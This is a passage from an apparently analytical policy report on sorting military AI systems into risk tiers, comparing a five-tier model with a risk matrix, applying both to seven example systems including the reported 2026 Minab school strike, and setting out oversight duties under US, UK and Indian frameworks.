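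- **Response** is whatever reduces the risk, such as a limit on where or how long the weapon can operate, a way to switch it off remotely, or an outside audit.

A drone that hunts tanks presents the same hazard in an empty desert as on the edge of a city, but the exposure is very different. The scheme can also justify more lenient treatment than a list of weapon features would. Blanchard and colleagues think even a highly unpredictable system might be acceptable under certain conditions if its actual impact is negligible.

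The four parts interact. Some factors add up, others make each other worse, and one failure can set off a chain of others. For example, a drone that loses its radio link (hazard) can no longer receive the command to stop (response). Accounting for these interactions makes classification more realistic but harder to repeat, because two officers who weigh them differently will reach different answers. Blanchard and colleagues accept that such judgements are partly subjective. They would have assessors record how good the evidence behind each estimate is, and treat a low estimate based on weak evidence like a higher one based on strong evidence. They feed the results into a risk matrix, a grid of likelihood against severity.

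### How much risk a community will accept

For Blanchard and colleagues, the size of a risk does not settle whether a weapon is acceptable. That also depends on the community's risk appetite, meaning how much risk it will take on in pursuit of its aims. To make the trade-off explicit they use a formula from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy, who developed it for cases in which two legal principles collide:

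*W*(x,y) = (*I*(x) × *W*(x)) ÷ (*C*(y) × *W*(y))

Here x is the principle that the weapon endangers, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, and y is the interest that the weapon serves, such as national security. *I*(x) is how seriously the weapon would interfere with the principle in this situation, which depends largely on the size of the risk. *C*(y) is how important serving the interest is in this situation. *W*(x) and *W*(y) are the weights the community gives the principle and the interest in general, before considering any particular weapon. A result above 1 favours protecting the principle, a result below 1 favours accepting the risk, and at 1 the two sides balance.

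Blanchard and colleagues assign no numbers, because any they chose might look arbitrary, but invented ones can show how the formula works. Let 1 mean light, 2 moderate and 4 serious. Suppose a weapon interferes moderately with the protection of civilians and brings a moderate military benefit, so *I*(x) and *C*(y) are both 2. A country at peace that gives civilian protection a weight of 4 and the military interest a weight of 2 gets (2 × 4) ÷ (2 × 2) = 2 and rejects the weapon. A country under invasion that reverses the weights gets (2 × 2) ÷ (2 × 4) = 0.5 and accepts it.

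The formula's result falls below 1 when *C*(y) ÷ *I*(x) is greater than *W*(x) ÷ *W*(y), so the ratio of the weights is in effect the minimum benefit a country requires per unit of interference. The peaceful country requires more than twice as much benefit as interference, and the invaded one requires more than half as much. Better testing data could bring their estimates of *I*(x) together, but it would not change the weights. States could therefore share a method for estimating risk and still set different thresholds for accepting it.

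The formula suits some legal rules better than others. Under international humanitarian law's rule of proportionality, commanders must weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage. But the rule of distinction, the example Blanchard and colleagues use, forbids deliberate attacks on civilians however great the advantage. A hierarchy that used the formula for everything might suggest that a large enough military benefit could justify a weapon unable to tell soldiers from civilians. Drafters should apply the absolute rules first and use the formula, if at all, only for weapons that pass.

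A risk hierarchy also has to reflect some group's appetite for risk. Blanchard and colleagues want a legitimate forum of many stakeholders to settle what that appetite is, but acknowledge that a global community is much harder to define than a national one. The public in a country that fears invasion and people living under another country's drones would probably weight the criteria very differently.

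### Lists of uses

The other way to build a hierarchy is to list uses by name. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the best-known example. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, summarises its four levels:

- unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, which the Act prohibits
- high-risk uses, such as AI in law enforcement or in decisions about access to jobs, which need a formal assessment before they reach the market
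- limited-risk uses, such as chatbots and deepfakes, which need labels
- minimal-risk uses, such as spam filters, which need only voluntary codes

The Act's military exemption ends when someone adapts a system for civilian use. Romansky thinks the Act has lessons for military AI too, partly because developers can tell early which rules their product will have to meet. Lists have this advantage because an engineer can look up "spam filter", but might need a lawyer's help and a week to assess hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response.

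The Act's content transfers less well to military use than its form. Shanahan considers the Act a useful starting point but finds that its principles, which centre on fundamental rights, democracy and fairness, differ in basic ways from what a military needs. A legal weapon may be designed to kill enemy soldiers, so "could seriously harm a person" cannot be the test for a high tier. The test should be whether the harm would be unlawful, unintended or far larger than expected.

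The Act also puts every use that it doesn't name elsewhere into the lowest tier. This is tolerable for civilian software, since most of it is fairly harmless, but under the same rule an unforeseen weapon would start with no duties attached. A military hierarchy should place unlisted weapons in the high tier until someone shows that they belong lower.

In October 2024, the Biden White House published its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which prohibited some uses of AI and required extra safeguards for others it designated "high-impact". It prohibited removing human control over informing and executing nuclear decisions, which had been a pledge since 2022. It also prohibited using AI to estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff. High-impact uses included identifying people in real time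 from biometric data alone for military action. Autonomous weapons remained under a separate Pentagon directive, 3000.09, which requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before fielding.

The casualty entry is less strict than the word "prohibited" suggests. An army may use the software if it tests it and trains its staff, so the entry is in effect a duty. Conditional bans like this may be a good way to reach agreement, but they make a top tier look stricter than it is. The framework's status has also become less certain since January 2025, when President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for it and told officials to review the actions taken under that order. Anyone citing the framework as current American policy would first need to check its status, but it remains useful as a drafting model either way.

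China has promoted managing AI in tiers according to risk, most prominently in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. The initiative doesn't extend the tiers to military AI, but separately urges states, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in using it. The nearest equivalent is China's 2022 working paper, which sorts autonomous weapons into categories but doesn't cover decision support. A negotiator could still cite both documents in Beijing as evidence that China has already accepted the idea of sorting AI by risk, and of sorting weapons in particular.

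### Whether decision support belongs below weapons

The five-tier model places every decision support system below every weapon. Shanahan reasons that risk tolerance might be higher for software that plans an attack than for a weapon that carries it out, although the software still needs thorough testing. Blanchard and Bruun describe a difference that supports this reasoning. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision support system leads to harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

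How much protection that person provides depends on what they can do in the time they have. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias can turn people into passive approvers, and that software design as well as human error can cause this. They add that software can shape a decision much earlier than a weapon can, for instance by determining which potential targets an analyst sees. An analyst can reject a bad target on the list but cannot easily notice that the software left a hospital off the map.

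Risk also depends on how many targets a system handles. Suppose autonomous drones attack 100 targets and misidentify 5% of them, which makes 5 wrongful attacks. A targeting program with the same error rate proposes 5,000 targets, 250 of them wrong. If reviewers approve all the good proposals and catch 80% of the bad ones, 50 wrongful attacks get through. The program's error rate after review is about 1%, much lower than the drones', but it causes ten times as many wrongful attacks. The reviewers would have to catch 98% of the bad proposals to bring the number down to 5. At ten minutes per target, the review would take more than 800 hours, and an army that bought the software for speed may not want to spend that much time.

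These numbers are invented, and they leave out the attacks that analysts would have got wrong without the software. If the software replaces slower and less accurate work, it may save civilians. Blanchard and Bruun mention suggestions that AI could improve estimates of civilian harm by mapping critical infrastructure. But the example shows that having a person decide doesn't necessarily lower the risk, because the software may also greatly increase the number of decisions.

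Nuclear advice exposes a worse problem with the model. Level 1 covers AI that would replace human judgement in authorising or launching a nuclear weapon. Software that only recommends a nuclear strike to a president is decision support, so on a literal reading it falls into Level 4, below a ship's defensive gun. Hardly anyone would defend that ranking. The Biden framework avoided it by listing uses without first separating weapons from software, and its prohibited uses included the casualty estimates as well as nuclear decisions.

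There are reasons to keep weapons and support software separate. Weapons already go through legal reviews and testing that software often does not, and a tier for "critical" support at least brings targeting software into the hierarchy, whereas the weapons talks in Geneva leave it out. Classifying all of this software with the high-risk weapons would put off governments that depend on it, perhaps including India, whose forces are only beginning to buy it. It would also put a program that checks a target list for hospitals at the same risk level as one that writes the list.

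It would be better to sort both weapons and software by what happens if the output is wrong, and by how likely a person is to stop the harm. Four tiers are enough:

| Tier | A use belongs here if |
| --- | --- |
| Excluded | it decides on, launches or recommends the use of nuclear weapons, or it attacks targets and keeps changing how it selects them after testing |
| High | it selects and attacks targets in any other way, proposes targets that people cannot check against independent evidence in the time available, or steers a nuclear weapon after a person has ordered its launch |
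| Medium | it carries out attacks that a person approves one by one, proposes targets that people can and do check, or attacks only incoming missiles in an area closed to other traffic |
| Low | an error could contribute to an attack only if several people missed it |

If a use meets the tests for two tiers, the higher tier applies, except for missile defences that meet the narrow condition in the medium tier. This hierarchy puts autonomous weapons that seek out people in the high tier, as Shanahan's version would allow. States that want wide support from treaty campaigners could move these weapons to the top tier, but would probably lose US support. Drafters should make this political choice openly rather than leave it to a definition.

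### What moves a use, and who decides

A use can change risk tier without any change to the hardware. The most obvious reasons are a move to an area with more civilians, a switch to a more autonomous mode, or an update that changes how the software picks targets. The same program may also move from medium to high risk if an analyst who had ten minutes for each proposed target now has one.

Safeguards can move a use to a lower risk tier, but only if they work when needed. A limit on where a drone can fly is unreliable if it depends on satellite signals that an enemy can jam, and a switch-off command cannot work after the radio link fails. Assessors should therefore judge the use as if its most fragile safeguard were missing, and lower the tier only if the result is still acceptable.

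Urgency should not change a use's risk tier. Shanahan includes urgency, operational need and opportunity cost in the context that assessors consider. These are good reasons for a government to accept a risk, but they do not reduce it. If they could lower a tier, states could reclassify their most dangerous weapons as medium-risk at the start of a war. Blanchard and colleagues handle this better because they estimate the risk before considering whether the benefit justifies it. A drafter could keep that order by leaving the use in its tier and allowing emergency exceptions for which a named official is responsible.

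Every party that could plausibly classify a system's risk has a weakness. Developers know the system best but want to sell it, and commanders know the conditions it would be used in but want to use it. An international panel would be more neutral, but no state would show it enough information to judge.

Shanahan hopes that states which regulate themselves might still agree on a common vocabulary and method of assessment. He considers a single universal framework neither feasible nor advisable if it ignores differences between systems and their conditions of use. This suggests that states could agree together on the tests for each tier and apply them to a few well-known systems as reference cases. Each state would then classify its own systems, using an office separate from both the developer and the unit that wants the system.

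The reference cases matter because people read the same words differently. Two governments may both accept "people can and do check" when one means twenty seconds of checking and the other twenty minutes. If they first agree on where Patriot's automatic mode belongs, and why, they can compare their own less public systems with it. Other states could make the same comparison using photographs and reported strikes, and question a classification that seemed too low.

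## Sorting military systems into tiers: a worked example

States that want to agree on reference cases need a method that gives a defensible tier when somebody applies it to a real system. The five-tier model and Blanchard and colleagues' risk matrix are two of the most detailed public methods, and they disagree badly about some systems. Seven examples show where:

- a program that forecasts when aircraft parts will fail
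- a ship's gun that, in automatic mode, fires at incoming missiles without waiting for a person
- a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target, then dives into it) that hunts armoured vehicles in an area its operator has chosen
- software that nominates targets for a person to approve
- a language model that drafts attack plans for staff officers
- a classifier that labels events in nuclear early-warning data as "attack" or "no attack"
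- an AI with the authority to order a nuclear launch

### The five-tier model

The maintenance program is decision support with no direct connection to fighting, so it goes in Level 5. Panwar (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, explicitly includes logistics and maintenance in that level, but would still check such software for fragility and for badly chosen or poisoned data.

In automatic mode, the ship's gun is a fully autonomous weapon. Panwar counts a weapon as fully autonomous even if a person watches it and can stop it, because such supervision is hard to exercise in a fast battle. Fully autonomous weapons normally go in Level 2, but the gun can only defend, so it drops to Level 3. Panwar gives the American Phalanx gun as an example. The exemption is narrow because most weapons can attack as well as defend.

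The loitering munition is autonomous and offensive, so it goes in Level 2. Panwar puts the Turkish Kargu-2 drone there too, citing a 2021 UN report that it had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya. There were also reports, later denied, that the drone could recognise faces and pursue particular people, which Panwar says would move it to Level 1. But Panwar's Level 1 covers autonomous weapons that seek out "combatants as a class" as well as named individuals, so the attacks described in the UN report would seem to qualify the drone even without face recognition. The loitering munition stays in Level 2 because it looks for vehicles, even though the vehicles have crews.

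The target-nominating software and the attack-planning language model both directly support fighting, which puts them in Level 4. Shanahan's example for that level is a generative model that plans attacks. The nomination software is harder to place if it is connected to launchers, because it could then be part of what Panwar calls a network-centric weapon, in which the sensors, the deciding software and the launchers are in different places. Such a weapon belongs in Level 2 if the software decides alone. If a person approves each attack, the network as a whole is a semi-autonomous weapon in Level 3. The definitions don't seem to settle whether the connected nomination software is part of such a weapon or a separate planning tool.

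The early-warning classifier has the same problem, with higher stakes. Panwar groups intelligence and surveillance systems with decision support, which puts the classifier in Level 4. But it goes in Level 2 if the warning system and the missiles count as one semi-autonomous nuclear weapon. The launch-ordering AI is the easiest to place because it is the standard example of Level 1.

Panwar tried the model on more than 25 existing weapons and seven notional or generic ones, and fit each into a category. That is decent evidence that the categories cover the range of military systems, but not that their order matches the harm the systems would do. Panwar also notes that outsiders often can't observe how autonomous a weapon is, so only its developer or user would know.

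### The risk matrix

Blanchard and colleagues rate a system by the severity of the harm (the row) and its likelihood (the column). These ratings come from the preprint of their article, so anyone quoting them in a negotiation should compare them with the version published in *Digital Society* in 2025.

| Severity | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
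| Major | low | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Serious | negligible | high | high | extreme | extreme |
| Moderate | negligible | low | high | high | high |
| Light | negligible | negligible | low | high | high |
| Minimal | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible |

The matrix was designed for autonomous weapons, so applying it to software goes somewhat beyond its intended use. Its designers call it an initial framework and cite critics of risk matrices, so some of the problems below would not surprise them.

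The preprint names the severity levels without defining them. Here, moderate harm means up to ten deaths, serious harm means dozens or hundreds, and major harm means thousands or more. Likelihood is the chance that one armed force's use of the system causes such harm at least once in a year, and for the weapons and targeting tools it is a year of war. All the inputs are assumptions:

- **Maintenance program:** a missed fault brings down an aircraft, with a chance of 1%.
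- **Ship's gun:** it hits a friendly aircraft, with a chance of 2%. This happened in 1996, when a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived.
- **Loitering munition:** in the earlier example, drones made 5 wrongful attacks out of 100. If each has an even chance of killing civilians, at least one does so with a chance of 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%.
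- **Nomination software:** in the same example, 50 wrongful attacks got past the reviewers. If 1 in 50 of these hits a crowded building, the chance of at least one such strike is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.
- **Attack-planning model:** staff officers rework most drafts, which leaves a 10% chance that a bad plan kills dozens.
- **Warning classifier:** it gives one false alarm a decade, as in the earlier example, and leaders launch on 1 in 1,000 of them. The chance is 0.1 × 0.001, or 0.01% a year.
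- **Launch-ordering AI:** it wrongly launches with a chance of 1%.

Assessors then adjust for weak evidence. In the preprint's example, this adjustment raises a likelihood from the lowest band to the next. The maintenance program and the gun have long service records, so their evidence counts as strong here, and the evidence for the other systems counts as weak.

| System | Five-tier level | Assumed harm | Assumed chance in a year | Assumed evidence | Matrix rating | Adjusted rating |
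| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintenance program | 5 | moderate | 1% | strong | negligible | negligible |
| Ship's gun | 3 | moderate | 2% | strong | negligible | negligible |
| Loitering munition | 2 | moderate | 97% | weak | high | high |
| Nomination software | 4 | serious | 64% | weak | extreme | extreme |
| Attack-planning model | 4 | serious | 10% | weak | negligible | high |
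| Warning classifier | 4 | major | 0.01% | weak | low | high |
| Launch-ordering AI | 1 | major | 1% | weak | low | high |

Under both methods, the maintenance program needs little attention and the munition needs a lot. The five-tier model puts the nomination software below the ship's gun, while the matrix puts it above everything else. The rankings differ because the five-tier model has no criterion for the scale of the software's use. The matrix's ranking of the software seems more accurate.

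It is much too sensitive, though. If the program proposed 1,000 targets instead of 5,000, ten wrongful attacks would get through, and the chance that at least one hits a crowded building would be about 18%. The unadjusted rating would drop from extreme to negligible.

Part of the problem is that the "serious" row has no "low" rating, so a 19% chance of killing hundreds of people is rated negligible and a 21% chance is rated high. The attack-planning model's rating therefore depends entirely on whether its assessors admit that their evidence is weak.

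The preprint's scale also doesn't specify a time period. With a 1% chance of error each year, the launch-ordering AI has about a 21% chance of at least one wrongful launch over 23 years. An assessor would therefore rate it "low" year by year but "high" over its service life, even without any adjustment.

### Why the matrix underrates rare catastrophes

No method should rate an AI that might start a nuclear war by mistake as low risk. The adjustment for weak evidence only raises it to "high", the same rating as the loitering munition. Even with that adjustment, it would be rated "extreme" only if its chance of a wrongful launch were at least 40%. No government would knowingly build such a system, so in practice a launch-ordering AI can't reach the top rating.

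Ranking the systems by expected deaths gives a very different result. If a wrongful launch kills 10 million people, a 1% annual chance of one means 100,000 expected deaths a year. If a wrongful attack by the munition kills four, a 97% annual chance means about four. Before adjustment, the matrix rates the AI lower than the munition, although the AI's expected toll is about 25,000 times as large. The warning classifier gets the same ratings as the AI, but its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, a hundredth of the AI's.

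The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described the general problem in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008): wide bands put very different risks in the same cell, and a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He found that matrices do worst when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, so that more severe harms tend to be less likely.

A two-by-two grid is enough to show this. Likelihood and harm are each scored from 0 to 1, and each scale is split at one half. A hazard rates low if both scores are under half, high if both are over half, and medium otherwise. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and a harm of 0.4 rates low, and its risk (likelihood times harm) is 0.16. Another with a likelihood of 0.7 and a harm of 0.1 rates medium, but its risk is 0.07. If every hazard's two scores add up to 0.8, every medium hazard is a smaller risk than every low one. A government that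 used the grid to decide whether to fix a low or a medium hazard first would then always choose the smaller risk, so choosing at random would be better.

Military systems probably show this pattern fairly strongly. Armies don't field machines that are likely to cause a catastrophe, so the systems they do field tend to have either frequent minor failures or rare severe ones.

Giving severe harms more weight can help. *From intra- to extra-uterine*, a medical study of moving a baby from the womb to artificial life support, raised the weight of "major" harm from 4 to 12 to reduce grave risks even when they were unlikely. If an assessor multiplies severity by probability on the study's scales, a major but unlikely event used to score 4 × 1 = 4, less than a serious event that happened seldom, at 3 × 2 = 6. With the new weight it scores 12, as much as a serious event that happens frequently. A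 weight of 12 would still be far too low for nuclear war, which could kill millions of times as many people as one drone strike.

Narrower probability bands for rare events would help more. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, separates its bands by factors of ten or more and rates a 1% chance of a catastrophic accident as high risk. But its "catastrophic" category begins at a single death, so it gives a nuclear war and a fatal helicopter crash the same severity rating. Blanchard and colleagues mention replacing the bands with continuous scales that show the uncertainty of each estimate. That would separate the launch-ordering AI from the classifier, but someone would still have to make the estimates.

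### Setting the top tier by consequence

Nobody can credibly estimate a launch-ordering AI's chance of error. By the rule applied earlier to warning software, the system would have to run for about 300 years without a mistake to show that this chance is below 1% a year. For its expected toll to be as low as the munition's, the chance would have to be about 1 in 2.5 million a year, which would take 7.5 million years to show. Simulations would be no more convincing here than for warning software. Any estimate would also come from the government that wants the system, and rivals could not test it.

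The top tier therefore has to depend on what a system could do if it failed, however unlikely that failure is estimated to be. Severity alone would be too broad a test, because the warning classifier and even a submarine's navigation software could also contribute to a nuclear war. A workable test is whether the system could cause the catastrophe without any person being able to prevent it. Assessors can answer yes or no by checking what the system is authorized and connected to do. The launch-ordering AI meets the test and the classifier does not, as long as people actually judge its warnings.

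The best objection is that such a rule ignores benefits. Panwar acknowledges that some people see fully autonomous nuclear weapons as the ultimate deterrent. Suppose automatic retaliation cut the chance of an enemy first strike from 0.5% to 0.4% a year. If a wrongful launch and a first strike would kill about as many people, the automatic system would save lives on average as long as its chance of a wrongful launch stayed below 0.1% a year. Showing that it did would take about 3,000 years without a wrongful launch, and the deterrent effect is no easier to measure. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may still choose the automatic system, but it can't show other states that it chose correctly, which seems a good enough reason for them to want a flat exclusion.

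### The decision-support tier and the Minab strike

The argument for ranking targeting software below weapons is that a person can stop a wrong output from leading to an attack. A strike in Minab, a city in southern Iran, is a hard test of that argument.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026). Counts of the dead range from 157, reported by a UN mission, to about 180, and more than 100 were children. A preliminary American military inquiry found that the United States had carried out the attack, two US officials told The Intercept (*Pentagon Report*, 2026). US Central Command received the findings of a further investigation in April, according to the Californian broadcaster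 KEYT. By July the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor formally released the findings, the Associated Press reported in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The findings were still unpublished in late November, according to Newsweek.

Accounts of the cause therefore come from officials speaking to the press, but they are fairly consistent. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but a wall had separated the two since at least 2016, and the school had its own website. An intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes that database as a 1980s system that still relies heavily on manual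 input. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its record. Intelligence officers are supposed to verify old targeting data with newer images or data, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*.

The role of AI is less certain. Central Command was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar data and other intelligence. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons (Klare, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, 2026). Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target (EconoTimes, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026).

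Reporters also disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which Palantir had built into Maven. Military Times wrote that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes, while The New York Times (2026) wrote that it "does not directly create targets" but helps identify points of interest. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* concludes that the available reporting does not show that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. The retired general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision.

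Palantir denies responsibility for the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and says there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, and he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported.

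Several people who know targeting well blame human error. Former military officials told Semafor that "Humans — not AI — are to blame". Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the case, thinks the missile flew to the coordinates it was given. Outdated records have also caused such strikes without AI. In 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because officers used old maps to locate their intended target, and the databases that should have revealed the mistake did not have the embassy's current address.

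Even so, the reports describe how software can weaken the human check. Investigators reportedly found that Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to spot outdated intelligence, a task Palantir says is not its responsibility. If both accounts are right, the staff relied on the software for a check it was not meant to make.

More time would not necessarily have helped. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take about 167 hours of work, which 14 people could do in 12-hour shifts. But a reviewer who only reread the database record would still have seen the site listed as a naval base. Reviewers needed to check a recent image or search the web.

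Accuracy tests would probably have missed the problem too. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather. The figures are old, and Maven may have improved since. They also measure only whether software can recognise an object in an image, so a program with perfect recognition could still pass on a database entry that called a school a naval base.

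Blanchard and Bruun's framework helps explain the difference. They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and choosing how to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons work only in the mission phase, while decision support can influence all four, though they doubt that it yet contributes much to setting goals. The error at Minab entered during target identification and may have been in the database for a decade.

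This makes the usual precautions for autonomous weapons a poor fit. Limits on a weapon's range, flight time or target types would not have protected the school, because the missile apparently went where its planners sent it. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun focus on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard a wrong output. They don't conclude that software is more or less dangerous than weapons. They think the similarities and differences could justify adding targeting software to the weapons talks, starting a separate process for it, or doing neither.

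Reports from Gaza suggest that human review can fail even when the reviewers know that the software makes mistakes. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a program called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, although they knew that roughly 10% of the markings were wrong. If the 37,000 and 10% figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked up to about 3,700 people, though not all of them came under attack. The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants and describes the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

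Neither case shows how many people would have died without the software, but together they moderately support moving targeting software out of the five-tier model's fourth level, at least where reviewers lack the time or independent evidence to catch errors.

### The seven systems in four tiers

The four tiers proposed earlier (excluded, high, medium and low) classify most of the seven systems better because they depend on whether people can and do stop a mistake. The maintenance program is in the low tier. The ship's gun is in the medium tier when it fires only at missiles in an area closed to other traffic, and in the high tier near a civilian flight path. The loitering munition is in the high tier. The launch-ordering AI is excluded, whatever its estimated chance of error.

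The nomination software is medium risk if reviewers check each target against independent evidence, and high risk otherwise. The same test applies to the targets in the attack-planning model's drafts, and the model would be excluded if it recommended using nuclear weapons. Based on press accounts, Minab would count as a high-risk use, because recent images were available and the people approving the target apparently didn't check it against them.

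The four tiers, as written, rank the warning classifier too low. It doesn't launch anything, recommend a launch or propose targets, and an error leads to an attack only if several people miss it, so it falls in the low tier with the maintenance program. The high tier therefore needs one more entry, for any use that warns of a nuclear attack or directly informs a decision on using nuclear weapons.

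## Attaching duties to each tier, and how hierarchies fail

A tier matters only because of the duties it places on a state before and after the state fields a system. Moving the warning classifier from the low tier to the high one makes no one safer if officials treat both tiers the same way, so drafters should spend at least as much effort on the duties as on defining the tiers.

### A ladder of duties

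Most of what governments already require for military AI fits on a ladder of six duties, listed here from lightest to heaviest:

- registration: the ministry keeps a list of what each system does and which office answers for it
- logging: the system records its mode, its software version, every target it selects or proposes, and how long a person spent on each
- operator training: crews learn the conditions in which the system fails as well as how to run it
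- independent testing: a unit separate from the developer tests the system against a stated pass mark
- senior approval: named officials approve the system before development and again before fielding
- prohibition: nobody develops or fields it

The five-tier model described earlier could use them like this:

| Duty | Level 1: excessive risk | Level 2: high-risk weapons | Level 3: medium-risk weapons | Level 4: critical decision support | Level 5: non-critical decision support |
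| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | yes | no | no | only if it recommends nuclear use | no |
| Senior approval, twice | n/a | yes | no | if people can't check its output in time | no |
| Independent testing | n/a | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Operator training | n/a | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Logging | n/a | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Registration | n/a | yes | yes | yes | yes |

In the four-tier version, excluded uses carry the duties of Level 1, high-risk uses those of Level 2, medium-risk uses those of Level 3 and low-risk uses those of Level 5.

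Senior officials approve twice because they can change the design cheaply only before development, when they have no test results. Before fielding they have the results, but the state has already spent the money and will find it hard to refuse.

Applying every duty to every system would probably fail in practice, though it would be safer in theory. The Pentagon is building more than 300 projects with AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). If all of them needed both approvals, and each approval took half a day, an official on both panels would spend 300 working days on them. If only a tenth needed both, it would take 30.

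### What four national documents require

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets out the clearest public procedure. The department also publishes a voluntary scoring method, the *Defense AI Guide on Risk*. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936 in November 2024, and India described its evaluation framework to the UN in *AI in the military domain and its implications for international peace*. These frameworks differ a lot in who has to approve what.

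| Document | Rating | Who approves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 | autonomous weapon with no exemption | three senior officials before development and three before fielding |
| US Directive 3000.09 | exempt weapon | the ordinary acquisition chain |
| US Directive 3000.09 | software that is not a weapon | nobody, under this directive |
| UK JSP 936 | ethical risk, by likelihood and impact | more senior people for higher ratings, up to the top of the ministry |
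| India's framework | none | none named |
| US risk guide | a score for each risk | no fixed level; "escalated appropriately" if the score is too high |

Under Directive 3000.09, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in the reviews before development and before fielding. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. In the first, they check, among other things, that the weapon will break off an attack or ask for instructions if it cannot finish within the intended time and area. In the second, they check test results, training, the final legal review and the plan for monitoring the weapon in service.

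The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases, vehicles or vessels, and some non-lethal weapons used against equipment. Exempt weapons still need testing and a legal review. Of the seven systems sorted earlier, the ship's gun is exempt. The loitering munition needs both senior reviews because the directive doesn't count a class of targets, such as "tanks", as a target the operator has selected. The target-nominating software falls outside the directive. The five-tier model has a milder form of this weakness. The directive also has no forbidden tier.

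CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days, by 3 September, and reviewed every year after that. The Pentagon may since have replaced the 2023 text, so it is worth checking before quoting it. In May, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told senators that the policy "absolutely needs updating" and has to account for different levels of risk, according to Military Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue* (2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the reviews into law, require records of how systems select targets, and forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, considered the bill's passage uncertain.

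The effect of the reviews is hard to judge. After the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly declined to discuss particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders can't tell whether a review has ever stopped a weapon.

JSP 936 covers AI across British defence, including targeting software, which is an advantage over the American directive. Here too, outsiders can see the rule more easily than its effects. In autumn 2026, War on the Rocks (2026) was still urging the British government to invest in mandatory testing and in transparency about how it implements military AI.

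India's submission to the UN attaches no ratings or approval levels to the principles in its framework. An agreed hierarchy could fill that gap, for example by setting a different pass mark for reliability in each tier.

Users of the American risk guide score each risk by probability and consequence, choose safeguards, and score it again. A likely extreme event scores 12, and one that safeguards have made very unlikely scores 4. The guide's sample limits require every risk to score below 6 and allow no risk of harm to anyone. A score of 4 passes the numerical limit however extreme the event, which is the matrix problem described in the previous section. No lethal weapon could pass the limit on harm. Because users set their own limits, two offices can give the same system the same scores and reach opposite decisions.

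Even clear duties need staff to carry them out. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on 10 of the Pentagon's AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. KJZZ notes that some projects were at an early stage and that the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction. The division that teaches the principles had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts. Meanwhile, the administration sought $55 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group, up from $225 million, and proposed cutting the operational testing office's budget by two-thirds. US senator Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon whether the autonomous warfare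 group has anyone dedicated to limiting civilian harm.

### Ratings that start too low

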